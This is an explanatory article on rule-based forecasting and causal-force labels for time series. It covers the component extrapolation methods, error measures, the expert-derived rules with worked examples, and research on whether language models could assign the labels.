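# Rule-based forecasting and causal-force labels for time series

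## Time-series extrapolation and the idea of rule-based forecasting

Rule-based forecasting (RBF) is a procedure for extrapolating time series, which are measurements of one quantity at regular intervals. Its core is an expert system, a computer program that stores specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The rules combine forecasts from several simple statistical methods, weighting each method by features of the series and the analyst's knowledge of the subject. Fred Collopy and J. Scott Armstrong, two management researchers, developed the procedure in the late 1980s and early 1990s, mainly for annual economic and demographic data. *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1992) described a version with 99 rules, four methods and 18 features. The most distinctive feature is a label for causal forces, which gives the net direction in which the analyst expects outside factors to push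 the series over the years ahead.

### One series, several forecasts

An invented example shows why a forecaster might want such help. A firm sells 100, 118, 139, 159, 178, 186 and 191 thousand units in seven successive years, and the forecaster must predict sales in year 13. Sales grow by about 20 thousand units a year at first, but by only 5 thousand in the last year.

A forecast that assumes no change is 191. Extending a straight line fitted to all seven points gives 297, and extending a constant percentage growth rate fitted to the same points gives 404. The slowdown could mean that the market is full or that the firm had two poor years, and we can't tell which from the seven points alone.

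Forecasters estimate a level, which is where the series stands now, and a trend, which is the expected change per period. The horizon is the time from the last observation to the date being forecast, here six years. An additive trend adds a fixed number of units each year, while a multiplicative trend adds a fixed percentage. To fit a multiplicative trend, the forecaster takes logarithms, extrapolates a straight line and converts back. In the example, the two fitted trends differ by 15 thousand units at one year (217 against 232) and by 107 thousand at six years.

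Collopy and Armstrong left the form of the trend to the analyst, and found that their own judgment gave more accurate forecasts than choosing the form that fitted past data better. OTexts' *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* leaves out methods with multiplicative trends because they tend to forecast badly.

### The four component methods

The random walk, or no-change forecast, sets every future value equal to the last observation. It assumes there is no trend, or none worth extrapolating.

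Linear regression on time fits the straight line that minimises the squared distances to the data. It weights every year equally, so it suits a series whose slope has been constant and will stay constant. RBF uses the slope as its estimate of the basic trend. In the example, the slope is 16 thousand units a year, although the last two increases were only 8 and 5 thousand. The line also ends at 201 thousand in year 7, 10 thousand above actual sales, so regression can get the level wrong even before it extrapolates. This is one reason RBF weights the methods separately for level and trend.

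Holt's exponential smoothing allows the slope to drift. Each new observation revises the level and the trend, and older observations gradually lose influence:

new level = α × observation + (1 − α) × (old level + old trend)

new trend = β × (new level − old level) + (1 − β) × old trend

forecast *h* years ahead = new level + *h* × new trend

The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values put more weight on recent data. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, a starting level of 118 (the second year's sales) and a starting trend of 18 (the first increase), the level is 188.3 and the trend 14.9 by year 6. Together they imply sales of 203.2 for year 7. Actual sales are 191, so the new level is 0.8 × 191 + 0.2 × 203.2 = 193.4, and the new trend is 0.5 × (193.4 − 188.3) + 0.5 × 14.9 = 10.0. Adding six years of that trend gives a forecast of about 253. In RBF, "recent trend" means Holt's latest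 slope.

Brown's linear exponential smoothing reaches a similar result by smoothing the series with a single constant α, then smoothing the smoothed series again with the same constant. If S′ and S″ are the two results, the level is 2S′ − S″ and the trend is α/(1 − α) × (S′ − S″). With α = 0.5 and the same starting trend, the example gives a trend of 12.9 and a forecast of 272. In this standard form, Brown's method is Holt's with both constants determined by α, so the gap between 253 and 272 comes from the choice of constants. Collopy and Armstrong searched for the constants that best fitted the past when they used Holt's method, but used rules to set separate level and trend constants for Brown's.

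Forecasters have long argued about whether Brown's or Holt's method is better. Everette Gardner, a contributor to *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983), noted that theory favours Brown's. Holt's forecasts can oscillate for dozens of periods after a single shock. Yet Holt's method did slightly better in the M-Competition, the large comparison of extrapolation methods that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982.

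### Damping and averaging

Gardner also observed that most methods with a linear trend overshot the data at long horizons. Damped-trend smoothing is a remedy. Grabocka, in *Time-series Forecasting*, writes it as Holt's method with one more constant, φ, between 0 and 1. The constant multiplies the old trend wherever it appears in the updating equations, and the forecast becomes

level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend

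When φ = 1, this is Holt's method. When φ is below 1, each year adds less than the one before, and the forecasts flatten out. The textbook chapter *Trend methods* recommends values between 0.8 and 0.98. With φ = 0.9, the forecast in the example is 228 for year 13 and never rises above about 269.

| Method | Level in year 7 | Yearly change | Forecast for year 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walk | 191 | 0 | 191 |
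| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 193 | 7.6, then shrinking | 228 |
| Holt's | 193 | 10.0 | 253 |
| Brown's | 195 | 12.9 | 272 |
| Regression | 201 | 16.0 | 297 |
| Regression on logarithms | 208 | 11.7% | 404 |

The 1992 version of RBF used rules to damp the combined trend and did not include damped-trend smoothing among its components. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, suggested that damped-trend smoothing would be a useful addition.

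A forecaster who doesn't know which method suits the series can average the methods' forecasts. Weighting the four components equally gives 253 here, which happens to match Holt's forecast. Averaging helps when the methods err in different directions, because some of the errors cancel. Robert Winkler reported that in the M-Competition a simple average of six methods beat each single method on 53% to 70% of the series. Gardner objected that Holt's method did about as well on the median error, and better on squared error, which penalises large misses, without the trouble of running six methods.

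Collopy and Armstrong used the same M-Competition average as their main benchmark. It consists almost entirely of smoothing methods and includes neither the random walk nor regression. RBF's gains over it may therefore come partly from a better set of component methods and partly from the rules. Comparing RBF with a plain average of its own four methods would have separated the two effects.

### Measuring forecast errors

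A method can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, so in an ex ante test the researcher withholds the latest observations, forecasts them from the earlier ones, and then compares the forecasts with the actual values. Collopy and Armstrong followed the M-Competition in withholding six years from each series, which gave them one forecast per series for each horizon from one to six years. They also tuned the rules on some series and tested them on others.

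All six forecasts start from the same year, so one unusual starting year can spoil them all, and together they provide much less evidence than six independent tests would. David Pack, another of the commentators, found in a separate study of airline-passenger data that squared errors at different horizons from one starting point were highly correlated. Robert Carbone replied that he and Allan Andersen had moved the starting point forward step by step through 111 series, for two methods, and had obtained much the same accuracy, but their check covered only forecasts one step ahead.

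The simplest error measure is the absolute percentage error, which is the size of the miss divided by the actual value. The median of these errors across a set of forecasts is the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE). It is easy to interpret, and a few terrible forecasts barely change it, but it doesn't account for how hard the series was to forecast. For example, a 5% error is poor if the series hardly moved but excellent if it doubled.

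The relative absolute error (RAE) corrects for this. It divides the method's absolute error by that of the random walk, or no-change, forecast on the same series, so a value below 1 means the method was more accurate. Robert McLaughlin, a practitioner who thought that any model unable to beat the no-change forecast should be disqualified, examined the M-Competition's results for 68 monthly series. After seasonal adjustment, only six of 15 models beat it.

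Collopy and Armstrong summarised RAEs across series with their geometric mean (GMRAE), which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* ratios. Suppose that sales in the example turn out to be 232 in year 13 and that Holt's method also forecasts two other invented series.

| Series | Last value | Holt's forecast | Actual | Percentage error | RAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm's sales | 191 | 253 | 232 | 9.1% | 21/41 = 0.51 |
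| Second series | 50 | 58 | 60 | 3.3% | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Third series | 80 | 92 | 76 | 21.1% | 16/4 = 4.00 |

The MdAPE is 9.1%, against 16.7% for the random walk. The GMRAE is the cube root of 0.51 × 0.20 × 4.00, or about 0.74. An ordinary average of the three ratios would be 1.57, making Holt's method look worse than the random walk, because a ratio has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero. In a geometric mean, an error half as large as the random walk's and one twice as large cancel out. Very small denominators can still produce extreme ratios, so Collopy and Armstrong limited individual ratios to between 0.01 and 10.

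These choices came from a study by Armstrong and Collopy (1992), *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, which compared error measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series. Armstrong and Collopy recommended the GMRAE for tuning a model. For picking the most accurate method, they preferred the MdAPE, or the median RAE when there are few series. They rejected the root mean square error as too unreliable for comparisons across series.

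### Where the rules came from

In the 1983 commentary on the M-Competition, Paul Newbold complained that 22 of the 24 approaches ran with no human involvement, whereas any sensible forecaster would at least plot the data first. Lola Lopes, a cognitive psychologist, had run experiments in which subjects judged whether short strings of two symbols came from a random process. They did better once she told them what kind of pattern to expect, for instance that symbols tended to repeat. She argued that extrapolation programs were working like her uninformed subjects, and asked, "Why not inform the extrapolative systems as well?"

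Robert Fildes, who had taken part in the competition, disagreed with Newbold. A company that forecasts thousands of products every week does not have time to think about each one. Written rules help resolve this disagreement because experts do much of the thinking once, and a program then applies the rules with little effort. The analyst still has to supply some judgments for each series.

To find out what the rules should be, Collopy and Armstrong began with a postal survey of 100 people who had given talks at a 1987 forecasting conference, and 49 replied. In *Expert Opinions About Extrapolation and the Mystery of the Overlooked Discontinuities* (1992), they reported surprisingly few firm views. On average, 38% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with each of 12 guidelines for extrapolation. Asked whether simpler methods are more accurate when uncertainty is high, 32% agreed, 24%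 disagreed and 44% had no opinion. Two respondents were annoyed by the questions, perhaps because they thought the answers depended on the situation. That would be a fair complaint, and also a reason to use if-then rules, which can recommend different methods for different situations.

The survey did turn up one neglected topic, abrupt changes in a series. Of the respondents with an opinion, 92% thought such changes mattered for the choice of method. Armstrong then checked the indexes of 28 books on time-series forecasting in his own library, including one he had written, and found almost nothing about them. Abrupt changes were later involved in 11 of the 99 rules.

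For more detail, Collopy interviewed five researchers: Armstrong, Christopher Chatfield, Robert Fildes, Spyros Makridakis and Steven Schnaars. Their advice was sensible but vague. For example, Armstrong and colleagues recall advice to rely heavily on the no-change forecast if uncertainty was high or the past data showed "substantial irregularities". A programmer cannot code that without knowing what counts as a substantial irregularity and how much weight to give the no-change forecast.

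Collopy then gave the same five experts plots of six series and recorded them thinking aloud as they worked out how to forecast each one. These records, which psychologists call protocols, proved more useful because an expert facing a real series has to decide which features matter and how much weight to give each method. *Toward computer-aided forecasting systems* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1989) describes an example from a pilot study with two experts. One of them looked at a series with clear exponential growth. He saw good reasons to continue the trend, but he was uneasy about some points near the end and about the series being at the limit of its historical range. He put half the weight on a trend method and half on no change. When he saw what had happened, he remarked that he had got nervous, "but not nervous enough".

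Only the thinking-aloud sessions gave numerical weights of this kind. They took about five hours per expert, including the coding, compared with an hour and a half for an interview. They also missed anything that the six series did not contain. One expert had stated four rules in his interview that never came up while he was forecasting. Collopy and Armstrong therefore continued the sessions with one of the five experts for several months.

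The pilot ended with ten draft rules, nine of which reduce something, usually the trend. One of the experts described his rules as basically rules of conservatism.

RBF has to be judged by ex ante tests on series other than those used to develop it, because the way the rules were developed does not show that they are correct. In the pilot, the experts' own forecasts were no more accurate than a mechanical average, though six series are far too few to judge by. Armstrong supplied some of the rules and also helped choose which to keep. He and Collopy kept only rules that made sense to them, then adjusted those rules over hundreds of runs on an initial set of 36 series.

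### The order of work

A forecast with RBF goes through six steps:

1. Clean the data. The analyst deletes early years that reflect a different process and adjusts for one-off events. A strike cost General Motors 20% of its sales in 1970, the last year before the withheld data in one of Collopy and Armstrong's series, and the treatment of that single year changed the forecast substantially.
2. Identify the features. The program computes some of them, such as the direction and statistical significance of the basic trend. The analyst judges others from a plot, such as a sudden jump in level.
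3. Label the causal forces, using one of six labels that run from growth to unknown.
4. Weight the methods. The program builds a short-range model and a long-range model, each with its own weights for level and for trend.
5. Damp the long-range trend, more heavily as the horizon lengthens.
6. Blend the two models, shifting weight from the short-range to the long-range one with each further year.

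## Labelling the forces that act on a series

Someone at the hypothetical firm may well know whether its market is saturated or it has just had two poor years. In RBF, the analyst records such knowledge as a single causal-force label.

Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, defined the labels by how the forces relate to the past trend.

| Label | Push if the trend has been up | Push if the trend has been down | Example |
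| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | Up | Up | Unit sales of an actively marketed product |
| Decay | Down | Down | Unit cost of making a technical product |
| Supporting | Up | Down | House prices, perhaps |
| Opposing | Down | Up | Inventory as a percentage of sales |
| Regressing | Towards a mean | Towards a mean | Percentage of births that are male |
| Unknown | ? | ? | Exchange rates |

To choose between growth, decay, supporting and opposing, the analyst can ask which way the factors would push the series if it had been rising, and which way if it had been falling. Each pair of answers matches one label. Regressing forces push the series towards a mean, so their direction depends on the level of the series and not on its trend. The mean can be the series' own long-run average or the average for similar series. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy give the example of a baseball player whose batting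 average over three games will drift back towards his past average or, if he is new, towards the average for new players.

In practice, a series can fit more than one label. Armstrong and Collopy labelled a French inventory series "opposing" because firms cut stocks when holding them becomes expensive and rebuild them when service suffers. That reasoning depends on whether stocks are high or low rather than on whether they are rising or falling, so "regressing" would also have been defensible. Armstrong and Collopy added that inflation and economic development push the same series up, which makes it a candidate for splitting into parts.

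### Why "supporting" is so rare

Holt's method extends a rising trend upwards and a falling trend downwards, whatever the series measures, so in effect it always assumes supporting forces. Yet Armstrong and Collopy found no such forces in the 79 series whose forces they could identify clearly, and Armstrong, Adya and Collopy still had no example after hundreds of series. They struggled to think of one, and suggested fashion crazes, or house prices in a neighbourhood that people avoid because prices there are falling.

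The "supporting" label fits only when the trend itself is the main cause of what happens next. Most outside factors push a series in one direction whatever its trend. Population growth and better products, for example, push sales up after a bad year as well as after a good one. The label is therefore rare, though the coders did use it for two of the 25 series they were less sure about.

Assuming that the forces are supporting is usually harmless. If a growth series has been rising, the supporting and growth labels both imply a further rise, and Holt's method extrapolates in the right direction. The assumption causes errors when sales of a growing product dip for a couple of years, because Holt's method then projects the dip into the future.

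### Coding a series

The analyst fixes the forecast horizon before labelling a series, because the label can depend on it. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy point out that the causes of daily stock market movements are unknown, whereas growth forces drive the market's long-term trend.

The analyst next lists the factors that affect the series. For unit sales of computers, Armstrong, Adya and Collopy list rising incomes, a growing population, more capable machines, more software and falling prices. All of these increase sales, so the label is growth. Suppose the firm in the example is about to enter a new region, but a rival will launch a better product next year. If the analyst thinks the rival's product will have the larger effect, the label is decay. If the analyst can't tell which effect will be larger, the label is unknown. "Unknown" can therefore mean either that the analyst knows little about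 the series or that the analyst knows the factors but not their net effect.

The analyst has to choose the label from knowledge of the subject, not from the plot, because the program already works out the direction of the basic and recent trends from the data. An analyst who writes "growth" next to every rising line and "decay" next to every falling one has in effect labelled every series "supporting". Such labels could never contradict the trend, so they would add no information.

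Labelling a series takes an expert less than a minute, according to Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, and one label can often serve a whole group of related series. This small effort is the main argument for using labels instead of a full causal model, which requires the forecaster to know which variables matter, collect data on them, estimate their effects and forecast each one. Forecasting those variables can be harder than forecasting the original series. A sales manager can be confident that "growth" is the right label for a product's sales without knowing how much of the growth comes from advertising and how much from lower prices.

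Because each judgment took under a minute, Armstrong and Collopy checked how reliable their labels were. Each independently coded 126 annual series from the M-Competition, and one of them coded the series again about three months later. They counted a label as clear only if the two of them agreed, the repeat coding matched and neither felt uncertain. They could not identify any force for 22 series. Of the other 104, 79 were clear and 25 unclear, so only 63% of the original sample passed every check. They had more difficulty with product sales, identifying the forces for only about half of a sample of about 50 series from another researcher, Steven Schnaars.

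The two coders agreed on 81% of the series. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy considered this acceptable and better than chance, since there were five labels to choose from. Chance agreement would be 20% if the five labels were equally common, but growth forces acted on 68% of the 126 series. Two people who each wrote "growth" on a random 68% of the series would agree on about 46% from that label alone (0.68 × 0.68). The coders clearly did better than that, though by less than the comparison with five labels implies. They had also built the system together, and coders who hadn't worked on it might agree less often.

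### When a label expires

A label describes the years ahead, so it can go out of date. Armstrong and Collopy mention a firm that withdraws marketing support from a product, which changes the forces from growth to decay. The forces also change during an epidemic. In the early stages, more cases mean more carriers, so the forces are growth. Later, immunisation and other preventive measures work against any further rise.

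For annual data on ten epidemics in China, Armstrong and Collopy automated the switch by treating the forces as contrary to the trend from any starting point where the yearly change had begun to shrink, which was 74% of them. The rule is convenient, but it uses only the data to detect the turn, whereas a label is meant to add information the data do not contain, such as the date of an immunisation campaign. They kept each label fixed in all their other tests, though they expected that updating it every period would help. Updating is easier if the analyst records, next to the label, the event that would overturn it.

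The choice of label can change a forecast a great deal, and a wrong label has just as much influence as a right one. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy used RBF to forecast the volume of mail sent by members of the US Congress, for which growth seemed the obvious label. They then imagined that members had to pay for their own mailings from 1976, and changed the label to decay. The program produced a very different forecast from the same past data. Because this was a thought experiment, it shows how sensitive the program is to the label, but not whether labels make forecasts more accurate.

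### The test on 104 series

To measure accuracy, Armstrong and Collopy ran RBF twice on the 104 series with identified forces, once with the labels and once with "unidentified" entered for every series and everything else unchanged. Of the 99 rules, 23 depend on the label.

| Series | Labels | MdAPE, 1 year | MdAPE, 6 years | GMRAE, 1 year | GMRAE, 6 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79 clear | Left out | 2.88% | 14.34% | 0.466 | 0.419 |
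| 79 clear | Used | 2.85% | 12.28% | 0.443 | 0.328 |
| 25 unclear | Left out | 3.52% | 13.03% | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| 25 unclear | Used | 3.36% | 13.93% | 0.740 | 0.814 |

For the clear series, labels made almost no difference at one year, but at six years they cut the MdAPE by 14% and the GMRAE by 22%. Armstrong and Collopy had predicted this pattern because causal forces have more time to act over a longer horizon. For the unclear series, labels slightly raised most of the errors, but the differences were not statistically significant. Across all 104 series, the six-year MdAPE fell by 12% and the GMRAE by 15%.

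RBF kept most of its advantage over a simple average even without labels. On these series, the M-Competition's equal-weights average had a six-year MdAPE of 19.6%, compared with 14.26% for RBF without labels and 12.53% with them.

Armstrong and Collopy concluded that forecasters should leave labels out when the forces are unclear. This advice is easy to follow, but the test doesn't show that doubt about the forces was the problem, because the unclear series were also harder to extrapolate. Only 64% of them had a statistically significant basic trend, compared with 96% of the clear ones, and they were twice as likely to have an unstable recent trend.

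A bigger weakness is that the test included few series with any label except growth. Of the 79 clear series, 73 were growth, three opposing, two regressing and one decay. The basic trend pointed up in 96% of them, so for nearly every series the label agreed with the trend. When the forces are unknown, the rules give the random walk some weight and damp the trend, but with a growth label on a rising series they extrapolate the trend more fully. The improvement on the clear series must therefore have come largely from extrapolating rising series less cautiously.

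If so, a forecaster might have done about as well by labelling all 79 series "growth" without examining them. Armstrong and Collopy did not run that comparison, which would have shown how much the minute of expert judgment improved the forecasts. Labels matter most where they contradict the trend, and the separate comparison with random-walk forecasts is better evidence for those series.

Hindsight may also have influenced the labels. The M-Competition appeared in 1982, so all the withheld years were over before Collopy and Armstrong started work on RBF. The program had no access to the six withheld years of data, but the coders had lived through them, and someone coding an industry's output in 1990 could hardly forget what happened to that industry in the 1970s. It is hard to say how much this helped. Much of the sample consisted of series like a country's national income, which can be labelled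 "growth" without hindsight. The coders were also at a disadvantage because they had only general knowledge of most subjects, and specialists might have chosen better labels.

### Could a language model do the labelling?

A company with thousands of products cannot ask two specialists to label each one, but a language model could label them all in minutes. Researchers have mostly studied a related task, context-aided forecasting, in which a model receives the past values of a series and a text about it.

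Early results were poor. *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 forecast the last fifth of each of 2,000 series, with and without captions and descriptions. Adding the text reduced the error for only 1,040 series, barely more than half, even though some of the text contained information about the period being forecast.

Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Key*, wrote 71 forecasting tasks by hand so that accurate forecasts would depend on the accompanying text. In one task, a cash machine will be out of service for a known period, so withdrawals must drop to zero. Llama-3.1-405B, the most accurate model overall, had a 67.1% lower error with the text than without it. Models occasionally missed by at least five times the range of the actual values.

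That model did worst on tasks that came with causal information, where its average error was 0.398, against 0.159 over the whole benchmark. ARIMA, a standard statistical method that uses no text, scored 0.440 on the same tasks, so the text gave the model only a small advantage there. The causal information described how one variable affects another, which is more specific than a net direction.

Newer models do much better. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) had models explain what the text implied for the forecast before giving any numbers, and compared the explanations with reference answers. The best two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave a correct explanation and at least halved the error on 75% of the tasks. In many of the failures, across models of all sizes, the explanation was right but the numbers did not follow from it, a problem Ashok and colleagues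 named the "Execution Gap". They also found that 13 of 17 models did better when correcting a statistical forecast than when forecasting from scratch.

This fits RBF well, because the labeller only has to get the direction right and a conventional program does the arithmetic. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, found no established evidence that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialised methods, and described hybrid systems that use the models for narrower tasks.

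*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing labels, with a benchmark of 10,000 cases. The forecasting model receives short structured statements instead of free text. Some describe the whole horizon, including the direction and shape of the trend, the seasonal pattern, and the highest and lowest values. Others describe local events, such as a sudden level shift. Providing both kinds reduced the error by 40.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 29.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

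These gains are an upper limit on what labels could do, because Liu and colleagues derived the statements from what actually happened, which a coder would not know in advance, and a causal-force label contains no highest or lowest value. On their own, the statements about the whole horizon cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 29% on short horizons but by only 4% on long ones, where RBF's labels helped most. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many different paths that fit the same broad description over a long stretch. Their horizons run from 30 to 900 steps, and the data include hourly electricity use, where getting the daily ups and downs right matters as much as the drift. That problem is smaller with six annual values, so the result does not contradict Armstrong and Collopy's, but it is a reason not to expect the same benefit from labels on high-frequency data.

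In practice, a labeller isn't given a correct account of the future. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gave research agents 279 forecasting tasks and had them search for the relevant facts in a collection of documents, some useful and some misleading. A forecaster based on Gemini had an error score of 0.341 with no context and 0.253 with the right context. With the context that four of the five agents found, its error rose to between 0.566 and 0.649. With the context from the best agent, Codex, it was 0.336, about the same as with no context. Codex recovered 28% of the useful evidence, and the others recovered less than 5%.

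On tasks written by domain experts, Codex also found less of the evidence about the future (16%) than of the evidence explaining the past (26%). A causal-force label depends mainly on evidence about the future. The documents were synthetic and many were designed to mislead, so an ordinary search might find more, although the real web also has conflicting and unreliable sources.

Language models also cannot easily replace the second coder. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked two models from different companies to estimate the direction and size of each variable's effect in a regression. This is the same kind of judgment, though not about time series. The models' errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the question and the two companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. If two models both write "growth",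 their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. Two models could easily reach the 81% agreement found between two people, but it would be weaker evidence than the human agreement was.

When Zou and Liu hid the names of the variables, one model gave the same uninformative answer every time and the other stayed at or near zero. The models' useful knowledge came from the names, and an analyst should likewise label a series from what it measures. But if a model's training data covers the period, the name can also lead it to reproduce what happened next. This is a worse form of the hindsight problem, because the training data may include the later figures themselves. Encouragingly, the clearest gain came on New York housing data from after the models' training, where the estimates cut the error by 5.8% compared with the best standard method. On 18 further problems, the estimates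 improved results on six and worsened them on four.

Several recent systems already use language models in ways that resemble parts of RBF. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the travel company Trip.com, in which a language model adjusts a statistical forecast through written proposals. Each proposal records an event, the period affected, the expected direction, the evidence and a level of confidence. A causal-force label would benefit from the same kind of record. For ticket sales on one Chinese air route during the 2026 Spring Festival, the average percentage error fell from 263% to 33%, though one holiday on one route is only a demonstration. In *SEER* (2026), the model keeps and prunes a list of lasting forecasting rules for each economic sector, which is closer to RBF's rule base than to its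 labels. The system in *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026) chooses and weights statistical forecasts, using only information that was available before the forecast date.

No published study appears to have had a language model assign the six labels and a rule base then use them. A good, fairly simple test would have the model label series whose outcomes came after its training, using each series' name and definition but not its plot. Researchers would compare its labels with those of human specialists, with "growth" for every series, and with labels swapped between series. Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026) used this kind of swap for written context in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*. They also found that texts that had failed to improve GPT-5.2's forecasts harmed larger models' forecasts more than smaller models', so a more capable model may also follow a bad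 label more closely.

Until someone runs such a test, the label should come from a person who knows the subject. A language model can help by listing factors the person may have missed and by arguing for a different label. If the argument leaves the person in real doubt, the label is "unknown".

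## Turning labels into forecast weights

In the program, a label is a condition in an if-then rule that changes a percentage. Collopy and Armstrong printed all 99 rules, so anyone with a calculator can trace how a label affects the forecast.

| Rules | Task |
| --- | --- |
| 1–10 | Clean the data and compute features |
| 11–27 | Set Brown's constants for the short-range model |
| 28–38 | Weight the methods for the short-range level |
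| 39–48 | Weight the methods for the short-range trend |
| 49–65 | Set Brown's constants for the long-range model |
| 66–74 | Weight the methods for the long-range level |
| 75–88 | Weight the methods for the long-range trend |
| 89–95 | Damp the long-range trend |
| 96–99 | Blend the two models |

Brown's constants alone take up 34 rules. Most of the long-range rules repeat short-range ones.

### Cleaning the data

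The first five rules change the data. Rule 1 deletes irrelevant early years, rule 2 takes logarithms for a multiplicative trend, and rule 3 corrects for known events. Rule 5 moves any remaining outlier to two standard deviations from the regression line.

Rule 5 does not cover the last observation, which has its own rule because an error there affects every future year.

The main example is the General Motors series, which ends in the strike year of 1970. Collopy and Armstrong saw the drop in the plot, judged that something unusual must have happened, and then learned about the strike. In such a case, rule 4 replaces the last observation with the average of that observation and the forecast RBF would have made for that year one year earlier. If actual sales were 80 and the earlier forecast was 104, the program would use 92 as the last observation.

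The average is a compromise, because the true level is close to the earlier forecast if the drop was a one-off but close to the observation if it was the start of a decline. Marking the year as unusual also triggers later rules that lower Brown's constants, so that the last change has less influence, and move 10 percentage points of trend weight from the smoothing methods to regression.

Collopy and Armstrong also adjusted the 1970 figure for the strike under rule 3, but found that rule 4 mattered more. According to Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, the resulting forecast was more accurate than forecasts from Holt's method and other methods in the M-Competition. This is weak evidence for rule 4, because the rule applied to only two series in the study. The equal split between observation and forecast is a sensible guess, but nobody had enough data to tune it.

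### Describing the series

The program uses fixed thresholds to compute eight of the 18 features. For example, a basic trend is significant if its *t*-statistic is above 2, and a recent run is long if the last six movements all went the same way. The analyst judges six more from a plot, including whether the basic trend has been changing and whether the recent trend is unstable. The last four come from knowledge of the subject: the causal forces, the form of the trend, any cycles, and adjustments for unusual events.

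The features judged from a plot retain some of the vagueness of the experts' original advice. Collopy and Armstrong define a "suspicious pattern" as a substantial change in the recent pattern, without defining "substantial". On the 36 series they both coded for their last test, they agreed 89% of the time on average, but only 81% of the time on whether the basic trend was changing and 75% on the form of the trend. These judgments can affect the forecast weights more than the causal-force label does. An unstable recent trend moves 20 points of trend weight to the random walk, whereas unknown forces move only 5.

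### Weighting the methods for the level

The short-range level starts with weights of 20% on the random walk and 40% each on Holt's and Brown's methods. Regression gets no weight because its line can end well away from the latest data. Signs of instability shift weight towards the last observation, by 10 percentage points for past jumps in level and 30 for an unstable recent trend. The long-range model starts from the same weights but gives regression 5 points if the basic trend is stable.

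The label has only a small effect on the level. Rules 36 to 38 compare the last observation with the forecast made for it a year earlier. They add 15% of the difference to the level if the causal forces point the same way as the difference, 10% if the forces point the other way, and 12.5% if the forces are unknown. If sales came in 8 thousand above the forecast, the rules would raise the level by 1.2 thousand with a growth label and by 0.8 thousand with a decay label.

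### Weighting the methods for the trend

The label has more influence on the trend. The table shows the starting weights and the main adjustments in percentage points. When a rule takes weight from several methods, or gives it to several, the table divides the amount equally among them.

| Rule | Condition | Random walk | Regression | Holt's | Brown's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39 | Starting weights | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
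| 40 | Forces unknown | +5 | −5 | | |
| 41 | Basic and recent trends differ in direction, or both run against the forces | +15 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 42 | Basic and recent trends differ in direction, and the basic trend is not changing | | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| 43 | Forces run against the basic trend | | −30 | +15 | +15 |
| 44 | Last six movements in the same direction | | −10 | +5 | +5 |
| 45 | Recent trend unstable | +20 | | −10 | −10 |
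| 85 | Basic trend not changing (long-range only) | | +15 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| 86 | Basic and recent trends differ in direction (long-range only) | +3.3 | −10 | +3.3 | +3.3 |

The random walk has a trend of zero, so giving it any weight shrinks the combined trend. Weights cannot be negative and must add up to 100%.

Suppose a product's sales have a basic trend of +16 thousand units a year but are now falling by 5 thousand a year, according to both Holt's and Brown's methods. The basic trend is significant and has not been changing, and the analyst sees no other warning signs. If the label is decay, rule 41 first changes the weights to 15, 15, 35 and 35. Rule 42 then changes them to 15, 35, 25 and 25, and rule 43 to 15, 5, 40 and 40. The short-range trend is therefore 0.05 × 16 − 0.80 × 5 = −3.2 thousand units a year.

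| Label | Random walk | Regression | Holt's and Brown's | Short-range trend | Long-range trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | 15% | 35% | 50% | +3.1 | +4.3 |
| Unknown | 20% | 30% | 50% | +2.3 | +3.5 |
| Decay | 15% | 5% | 80% | −3.2 | −2.0 |

The percentages are for the short-range model. The label determines whether the forecast rises or falls, because it sets which of two conflicting trends gets more weight. "Unknown" produces nearly the same forecast as "growth", because rule 42 gives more weight to the long-run trend whenever the forces do not oppose it.

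Rule 43 applies if the forces "are not in the same direction as the basic trend". Unknown forces have no direction, so a literal reading would remove the regression weight for them too, and the short-range trend would become −4.0. The table does not apply the rule to unknown forces because Collopy and Armstrong's explanation of it mentions only forces that oppose the trend.

### Damping a series that quadruples every year

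After setting the weights, the program works out what percentage of the long-range trend to remove for each further year. Rules 89 to 94 add up as follows:

- 5% if the forces are unknown
- 5% if the basic and recent trends differ in direction
- 5% for each of those two trends that runs against the forces
- (1 − R²)/6 if the long-range trend agrees with the forces, and twice that if it does not
- 5% for a suspicious pattern
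- 10% for an unstable recent trend

R² is the share of the variation in the series that the regression line explains. If R² is 0.88, the fourth item adds 2% or 4%.

Rule 95 then multiplies the trend by (1 − *D*)^(*h* − 1), where *D* is the total damping and *h* is the number of years ahead. With 5% damping, the first year's step is undamped, the second is 95% of the first, and the third is 90.25% of the first. For a multiplicative trend, these percentages apply to the logarithms.

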